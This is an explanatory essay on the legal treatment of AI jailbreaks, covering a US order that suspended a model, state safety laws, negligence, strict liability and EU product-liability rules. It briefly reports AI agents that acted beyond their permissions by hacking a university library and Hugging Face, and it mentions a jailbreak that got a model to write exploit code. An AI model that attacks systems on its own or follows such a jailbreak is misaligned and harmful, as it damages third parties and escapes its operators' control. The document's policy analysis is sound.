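Congress has not passed a law that requires AI models to resist jailbreaks, and the Trump administration has tried to limit what states require. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the privacy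 organisation EPIC has contested each later federal attempt to override state AI laws and argues that no president or agency can erase them.

Congress could override the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would block state laws on model development for three years. In exchange, it would create federal duties on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and give a role to independent organisations that verify companies' work. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that Illinois had also passed a safety bill for the largest models by then.

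Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a bill in July that LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A federal law could override SB 53, but as of early December 2026 SB 53 still applies in full.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

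With no federal law on jailbreaks to enforce, the US government used export controls against Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June 2026, when it also gave a few trusted partners the less restricted Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. A person close to the company told teiss, a security news site, that the government had approved the release.

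Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon warned the White House, and chief executive Andy Jassy took the concern to senior officials, according to the law firm Steptoe, which cites Axios. Amazon had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

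On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, requiring a licence for both models to be used abroad or by foreign nationals inside the United States. American law treats use by foreign nationals inside the country as an export to their home country. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the department threatened prosecution if Anthropic did not comply.

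The government never published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so its account of the danger comes mainly from officials speaking to the press. One told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the department acted after another company alarmed the administration by claiming to have jailbroken Mythos. The letter's stated concern, according to teiss, was that the models might reach foreign military intelligence. A former official told Fox Business that President Trump will force a company to make changes if it is slow to deal with problems. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat quoted by Steptoe, sided with the government and found it "very concerning" how far the models reached into federal and financial systems.

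Anthropic says that the bypass was minor, that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the flaws the bypass exposed were simple, already known and within reach of weaker public models. It later said that the Amazon researchers had only got past its filters on probably harmless requests, which it blocks as a safety margin, and had not reached the model's dangerous abilities.

The evidence that outsiders can check supports Anthropic's view of the jailbreak's severity. Anthropic named other models that produced the same results, and a group of security leaders led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in an open letter that the order had taken the best models from defenders without any real risk to justify it. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and within three days of the launch its filter had failed to stop something it was meant to stop. Officials who could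 not yet tell whether the method would reach further had reason to worry, even if it turned out not to.

The new filter that Anthropic trained with the government's help blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing an evaluation of the diversion risk the models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

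The 99% figure covers one technique and is a poor guide to how well the filter would work against a new one. Anthropic also reports that the government's testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, it is unclear what standard the old safeguards failed and the new ones met. The order worked as a duty of result, but nobody outside the government knew what result it required. Anthropic argued that a rule against any narrow bypass would halt every company's new releases.

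Export controls were also an odd tool. The order would have barred a French doctor working in Boston from using Fable 5, but not an American criminal using a jailbroken version. Lawfare points out that such controls had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that runs on American computers, which is why the House passed a bill in January to extend them. To justify a blanket ban, the department would have had to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point in dispute. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that no review by other agencies had taken place or was required, as S&P Global (2026) reported in July.

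The order cost Anthropic far more than any fine under SB 53 would have. Its newest model was offline for 19 days, although the company had tested it thoroughly and let the government test it too. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute that sets out a fair and transparent procedure. After the episode, it voluntarily made procedural commitments to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to report serious jailbreaks quickly.

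### Why legislators seldom demand a result

Anthropic's objection to the order also explains why legislators avoid absolute duties of result. A law that required perfect resistance would ban every general assistant. A legislator could instead require a certain level of resistance, as Chinese regulators have. In China, a chatbot generally has to pass a security assessment before it opens to the public. Under a 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, a service tested on sample questions should refuse no more than 5% of those it ought to answer and at least 95% of those it ought to refuse, so it may answer up to 15 of 300 forbidden questions.

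The Chinese test shows that a law can set a numerical safety threshold and also limit excessive refusal. But much of the test concerns political and other banned content, and it mainly checks a service's answers to a fixed set of questions, not its resistance to a determined attacker. Someone who made 50 independent attempts against a model that failed 5% of the time would succeed at least once in about 92% of cases. Whether a model met a stricter threshold in adversarial testing would depend on which attacks the testers chose. Fable 5, for example, withstood FAR.AI's fixed attacks but not always Franco's adaptive search. Developers would also train their models to pass the official test, while attackers would use methods it didn't cover.

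Legislators also know much less than developers about what is achievable. Rules about process can produce that information, because companies must record what they tested and found. Britain has gone less far and has no statute requiring developers to make models robust. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies, so it can publish a bad result but cannot order the company to fix it.

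A company can complete all the paperwork that process duties require and still sell a model that is easy to jailbreak. California's legislature seems to have understood this. In SB 53, it declared that the law's purpose is transparency and that safety will also depend on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The law leaves courts to judge whether developers took enough care.

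### What a breach proves in a damages suit

Neither state law lets a victim sue for a breach. The RAISE Act expressly rules this out, and only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. But both laws leave victims' other legal rights intact, so someone suing for negligence can try to use a breach as evidence.

In many American courts, breaking a safety law can establish carelessness. Under California's Evidence Code, courts presume a defendant was careless if it broke a law, the breach caused the injury, the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim was among the people the law was meant to protect. Suppose a company's published plan promises a filter on biology questions, but the company switches the filter off to save computing power, and a terrorist then uses the model to make a toxin that kills 60 people. All four conditions seem to hold, so the company would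 have to justify what it did. If the company had instead published its plan a month late, it would still have broken the law, but the presumption would not apply because the delay did not cause the deaths.

Victims of smaller attacks would find it harder to prove carelessness. Suppose the missing filter was meant to block hacking requests, and a criminal used the gap to shut down one hospital. SB 53 concerns catastrophes, so a court might hold that it was not meant to prevent this kind of injury and refuse to presume carelessness. The plan would still help show that the company considered the filter necessary and could have provided it.

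Breaching a safety law is stronger evidence of negligence than complying with it is of care. American courts generally treat compliance as evidence of care, but not as a complete defence, because such laws usually set a minimum. This applies even more strongly to SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, because the company writes the plan itself, and a plan it has followed may still be inadequate. The RAISE Act also preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else caused the harm, such as the person who broke its safeguards.

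Victims may find the documents more useful than the penalties. A published risk assessment shows what a company knew before a release. But developers may black out trade secrets and security details, and the incident reports they send to the state are exempt from public records laws. A victim would often have to sue first and get the rest through the court.

Private groups are also trying to enforce safety without waiting for an injury. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) mostly describes AI agents that acted on their own, for example by trying to hack a university's digital library, and seeks a court order rather than damages. The Unfair Competition Law often lets plaintiffs treat a breach of another statute as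 an unlawful business practice, but courts have yet to settle whether private groups can use it this way to enforce SB 53. The state has less need of that route. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Department of Justice accuses OpenAI of both misleading and endangering the public.

In the EU, a breach will carry more weight because, under the new Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if the victim shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered. The company can try to rebut the presumption. Once Article 15 applies, the applicant whose medical history leaked from the recruitment software could use the presumption by showing that the system was not appropriately robust. Article 55 is harder to use because it regulates models rather than finished products, and because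 a missing test report does not show that the model would have failed the test. But the Directive also lets a court presume a defect if a company refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, so a developer that hid a bad test result could lose the case for that reason alone.

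## Whether unavoidable failure calls for strict liability

A developer can obey all these laws, take every reasonable precaution and still see someone jailbreak its model and hurt people. If victims can sue only for carelessness, they get nothing from that developer. Some lawyers and politicians argue that it should pay anyway:

1. No developer can prevent every jailbreak, so some people will suffer harm even if every developer takes reasonable care.
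2. A rule based on fault leaves those losses with the victims, unless the attacker can pay.
3. The developer chose to run the risk and profits from it, while the victims had no say.
4. So the developer should pay, whether or not it was careless.

Test results support the first step better than the theorems do, because the theorems are compatible with very strong safeguards. Most of the dispute is about the last step, because the attacker chose to do harm and had far worse intentions than the developer.

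### Who bears the remaining loss

In the earlier Hand test example, a $2 million filter cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million harm from 4% to 1%, and extra monitoring is not worth its cost. Even a careful developer therefore leaves an expected loss of $1 million a year. The table assumes that the attacker has no money and that victims win every valid claim.

| Rule | What the developer does | Developer's yearly cost | Victims' yearly loss |
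|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Skips the filter | nothing | $4 million |
| Negligence | Installs the filter | $2 million | $1 million |
| Strict liability | Installs the filter | $3 million | nothing |

Strict liability doesn't make the model safer here. The developer still skips the monitoring, because spending $5 million to avoid $500,000 in damages isn't worthwhile under either rule. Strict liability only shifts the $1 million loss from the victims to the developer, which can recover much of it from its customers.

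Negligence and strict liability lead to the same precautions only if courts judge care accurately. A developer usually knows far more than a jury about which safeguards would work, so under negligence it risks little by leaving out one that no one in court will think of. Under strict liability, it has to pay for the resulting harm anyway. A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, adds that strict liability would give companies less reason to avoid tests that might later prove their negligence.

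### How much of a risky activity to have

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified another difference between the two rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A motorist who drives carefully still has some chance of hitting a pedestrian, and the chance grows with every mile. A court deciding negligence will ask whether the motorist drove carefully, but hardly ever whether the trip was worth making. Careful motorists therefore have no reason to consider the remaining danger when they decide how much to drive, unless they are strictly liable for the harm.

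Suppose the $1 million loss comes entirely from one feature that lets security testers attack live computer systems, and the feature earns the developer $700,000 a year after its costs. The developer would keep the feature under negligence, but under strict liability the feature would lose $300,000 a year, so the developer would have to raise the price, limit it to verified professionals or drop it. If testers won't pay enough to cover the damage, the feature may not be worth having.

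But a developer that pays for all the harm may collect only part of the benefit. When a tester fixes a hospital's computers, patients gain without paying the developer anything, so strict liability could lead the developer to drop a feature that does more good than harm. Shavell also showed that strict liability can weaken victims' incentive to take care. A hospital that expects full compensation has less reason to keep backups, so strict liability usually needs a defence for cases where the victim was careless.

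Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, applied strict liability to advanced AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil worries that ordinary damages can't deter the worst disasters, since a company that caused one would be bankrupt, or nobody would be left to sue, so Weil also proposes compulsory insurance, and punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes.

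If a $10 million accident revealed a one in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the punitive damages would be $1 billion. This is a sound way to price the risk of a disaster that nobody could pay for afterward, but the figure depends almost entirely on the jury's guess at the probability. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss, and this award would be 100 times the loss.

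### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts already impose strict liability for activities such as blasting with dynamite. Keith Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that they could do the same for advanced AI, because guardrails are bound to be imperfect and leave a risk that nobody can fully remove. A strict rule would also spare judges and juries from working out what reasonable care looks like in cutting-edge research.

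Under the *Restatement (Third)*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

Blasting meets the first condition because rocks can hit a house even if nobody has been careless. Jailbreaks do not fit it well because, even if the developer has taken every precaution, a person who uses a jailbroken model to attack a hospital is acting unreasonably, and the attack would not happen otherwise.

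Courts have rejected strict liability for handguns on similar grounds. In *Perkins v. F.I.E. Corp.* (1985), a federal appeals court applying Louisiana law held that an activity is ultrahazardous only if it can cause injury without anyone's substandard conduct. Selling a handgun to the public did not qualify, because the injuries came from people who misused the guns.

Once an activity qualifies for strict liability, a criminal's act might not end that liability. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves broke into an explosives store in Alaska and blew it up to hide the theft, damaging buildings up to two miles away. Alaska's Supreme Court held the companies in charge of the store strictly liable because it did not consider the thieves' destruction of evidence extraordinary. English law has been more favorable to defendants. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), someone deliberately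 blocked a basin and left the tap running, and the flood damaged a tenant's stock on a lower floor. The Privy Council held that the building's owner was not strictly liable for a stranger's malicious act.

Storing explosives counts as abnormally dangerous because they can go off even if nobody steals them. Similarly, an AI model might attack computers without being asked to, as OpenAI's agents allegedly did to Hugging Face in July 2026. If that can happen despite every precaution, courts could call such models abnormally dangerous and then, following the Alaskan case, hold developers strictly liable for some jailbreaks too. Porcaro uses the July attack as the main example, but OpenAI was testing the model with few safeguards, so the attack is better evidence of carelessness than of a danger that care cannot remove.

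The second condition is also a problem. The *Restatement* treats supplying electricity as common, although few companies do it, because almost everyone uses electricity. General chatbots look similar, but an experimental agent trained to break into networks does not. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered injury and property damage, not stolen data or lost money. The doctrine therefore fits most jailbreaks poorly, though it might suit a few unusually dangerous models.

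### When a product counts as defective

Product liability is strict in a narrower sense, since the victim must prove that the product was defective but not that the maker was careless. In a 1944 case about a Coca-Cola bottle that exploded in the hand of Gladys Escola, a California waitress, Justice Roger Traynor argued that the maker should pay without proof of negligence, because it could best guard against such accidents and spread their cost among its customers. California's Supreme Court adopted this view in 1963, and most other states followed.

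A court can easily apply the rule to a bottle with an unintended flaw by comparing it with the other bottles. A jailbreak usually exposes a weakness shared by every copy of the model, so the victim has to argue that the design itself is defective. Many American courts then ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and whether not using it made the product unreasonably unsafe. These questions involve much the same weighing as the Hand test.

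In the worked example, the model with the filter would not count as defective, and the victims would still bear the $1 million. Requiring a design defect therefore largely brings fault back in. Product liability can still help victims, because the court examines the product rather than the company's conduct. In some California cases, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Foreseeable misuse also doesn't excuse the maker, so a developer can't defend a missing filter by saying that nobody was supposed to attack the model.

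### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, including software used over the internet, so the argument over whether a chatbot is a product matters much less in Europe. Models on sale before that date stay under the old rules unless an update changes them substantially.

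Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its foreseeable uses, the security rules that apply to it and the needs of its intended users. According to the directive's explanatory recitals, a maker cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Anthropic's warning that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible would therefore not protect the company by itself.

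The recitals count some misuse as foreseeable, including the predictable behaviour of children. But they describe foreseeable use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". That description includes a teenager who jailbreaks a model by pretending to be writing a story, but not a criminal who jailbreaks one to attack a hospital. The recitals also accept that a security vulnerability can make a product defective, which covers an assistant that obeys a stranger's hidden instructions.

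According to the recitals, a third party's act does not reduce what the maker owes, even when that act is exploiting a security vulnerability. A developer whose model was defective therefore can't subtract the attacker's share, though it could for some losses in California. The rule helps only victims who can show a defect. If the public is entitled to expect no more than the best practicable safeguards, the victims in the worked example would still bear the $1 million.

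An English judge set a higher standard in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), under the 1985 rules. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when doctors knew that some blood carried the virus but could not tell which bags. The judge held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood, and that it did not matter whether the blood services could have avoided the infections. Later English judges have doubted that avoidability is irrelevant. If EU courts applied the same reasoning to jailbreaks, a developer could be liable for a failure that no precaution would have prevented. But the public did not know about the risk from blood, while most people have heard that users can trick chatbots.

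A maker escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not the company's own, and it applies for as long as the maker controls the product. The English judge refused this defence because the risk was already known, even though nobody could detect the defect in a particular bag. By that reasoning, a developer could not use the defence for jailbreaks in general. The developer might still try it for a wholly new type of attack, and the outcome would depend on whether the court treated the "defect" as that one weakness or as the model's general openness to manipulation. Member states may remove the defence for specific categories of product.

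Besides the presumptions for breaking safety rules and withholding evidence, the Directive has two that matter for AI. Courts must presume that a proven defect caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage. They must also presume a defect or causal link that is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, if the victim shows that it is likely. The recitals add that a victim can show this difficulty without explaining how an AI system works. The maker can rebut either presumption.

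The Directive's main limits concern the type of loss. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, or the destruction or corruption of private data. A patient injured when criminals shut down a hospital could claim, but the hospital could not. The Directive would not compensate someone who lost savings to a fraudster using a jailbroken model. Nor would it compensate clients whose confidential files an assistant had leaked, because a leak does not destroy or corrupt data.

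A developer could also argue that a harmful answer is information and not part of the product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a bad health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The tip had led a reader to leave grated horseradish on her foot for hours. A chatbot company has a weaker case, since it sells the software that produces the answers, but no court has settled the point under the new rules.

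The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in claims under national laws, which cover more kinds of loss. Most of those claims would still have depended on fault. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability rules, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right said that the AI Act was enough. Risto Uuk of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute said in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that some members see gaps that leave European businesses partly unprotected. The Product Liability Directive does leave such gaps, because it limits who can claim.

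### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, which would make every AI system a product under federal law. A developer would be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if it had taken "all possible care", and foreseeable misuse would not excuse it. But someone who sues over a careless design would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed. The bill has no separate design test for strict liability claims, so courts might well apply the same one, in which case the victims in the worked example would again get nothing.

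Other parts of the bill would change more. Victims could recover for purely financial harm, and companies could not use their terms of service to escape liability. A deployer who causes harm by deliberately misusing a model would be liable as if they were its developer. The bill counts people who use a system for their own purposes as deployers, so a jailbreaker who causes harm this way would owe damages. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the victim could recover from a deployer to the same extent. This protects victims, but a careful clinic that deploys a model could end up paying for a bankrupt developer's mistakes.

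According to the National Law Review, the bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, if the victim sued afterward. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, shows no later step. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The July attack has since drawn attention to AI agents. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill on civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). At a hearing the day before, Hawley summed up the idea as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). That is a natural rule for an agent that attacked someone on its own. When a user has jailbroken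 the model, people can reasonably disagree about whether the user or the developer caused the harm.

Strict liability would also leave some obstacles in place. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) found many obstacles to holding anyone liable for what a model writes under American claims over defamation, speech that is part of a crime, and wrongful death. Some claims require a guilty state of mind, which a developer seldom has about a particular answer. Strict liability would remove that requirement, but it would not settle whether the answer is protected speech or whether Section 230 shields the company.

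Section 230 protection may depend on technical details, since a system that only quotes other people's websites has a better claim to it than one that composes its own text. Henderson and colleagues oppose both broad immunity and broad liability, and want the law to reward specific investments in safer design. Strict liability does that only indirectly, by making developers pay for failures and letting them choose the fix.

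### Dean Ball's safe harbour

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting careful developers instead of making them pay for harm caused by users' misuse. A government commission would license private organisations to set safety standards and to audit, every year, the developers that chose to join them. Certified developers would be immune from tort suits over users' misuse unless they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the commission withdrew an organisation's licence for negligence, every developer that organisation had certified would lose its immunity, which gives developers a reason to avoid the laxest organisations.

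Ball compares AI with the telephone network and electricity. Victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company for the swindler's call, and society deals with such crimes through other laws. Ball also argues that foreseeability sets no real limit here, because intelligence is involved in everything people do. A developer liable for every foreseeable misuse would have to pay for much of what goes wrong in the world.

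The comparison with a phone company is weak, because the company passes on words without knowing or choosing them. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, contrasts such carriers with publishers, which are liable for what they print, and describes a German ruling that made Google liable for its AI search summaries. A model, by contrast with a phone company, composes its answers, and its developer has trained it to refuse some requests. Liability could also be limited to the dangers that safeguards are meant to prevent, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, rather than cover everything people do with intelligence.

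In the worked example, the victims would bear the $1 million loss under certification, as they do under negligence. They would do worse than under negligence if a certified developer was careless but not grossly so, for example by leaving a published jailbreak open for a few weeks. In return, specialists rather than juries would set the standard of care, and companies would know it in advance. The immunity would not cover a developer whose model escaped during testing and began defrauding people, and Ball thought few would dispute that developer's liability.

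Ball's argument about the cost of lawsuits is stronger. By the estimates cited, about half of the money awarded in American tort cases reaches victims, compared with about 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries, which pays without a lawsuit over fault. If developers paid into a similar fund, certified companies could keep their protection and victims would still get compensation. The outline of Ball's scheme includes no such fund.

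### Whether developers could pay

Strict liability deters a company less when the harm it could cause exceeds its assets. Suppose a start-up with $10 million in assets offers the model from the worked example. Without the filter, it has a 4% chance each year of losing everything, which is an expected loss of $400,000 a year. The filter costs $2 million, so a start-up that cares only about money will skip it under both negligence and strict liability. Shavell also analysed this problem, in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

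Compulsory insurance, which Weil favours, is the usual remedy. An insurer that can pay the full loss has a reason to ask about the filter and charge more if it is missing. But insurers rely on losses being largely independent, and a single universal jailbreak could cause thousands of claims at once. They also need to predict what courts will do. Ball recalls that in the 1980s uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care providers and many others unable to afford or even find cover. A cap on each developer's liability would make the risk easier to insure but would leave the largest losses with the public. The EU Directive does not allow such caps.

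Large companies could cope with strict liability more easily than small ones. In the Fortune newsletter *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (2026), Kahn warns that strict liability might curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' markets. An open-weight developer can't watch for misuse, and if it gives the model away, it has no sales revenue to pay damages with. Ball argues that any liability rule would in practice be strict for these developers, because a company with a closed model can always do more. That overstates the problem under negligence, where a court would judge only whether the developer acted reasonably before the release. The burden on open-weight developers is a serious objection to strict liability for every model, but a weaker one if the rule covers only models that could help cause great harm.

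### Whether the user should pay instead

Strict liability does not excuse the attacker who broke the safeguard, because the victim can still sue them and a developer that has paid can usually try to recover the money. It is harder to decide who should bear the loss when the attacker has disappeared or has no money. In the worked example, neither the careful developer nor the victim has done anything wrong, but the developer chose the risk and can spread the cost. If it has 10 million paying customers, $1 million a year comes to ten cents each, while an injured person can't spread the loss.

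This reasoning is a better argument for compensating victims than for punishing developers, so a fund or compulsory insurance would satisfy it as well as a lawsuit. It is much weaker for adults who jailbreak a model for their own purposes and injure themselves, since they chose the risk and other customers would pay for their compensation. A rule that reduces damages when the victim is at fault can account for this while still protecting a child like Adam Raine.
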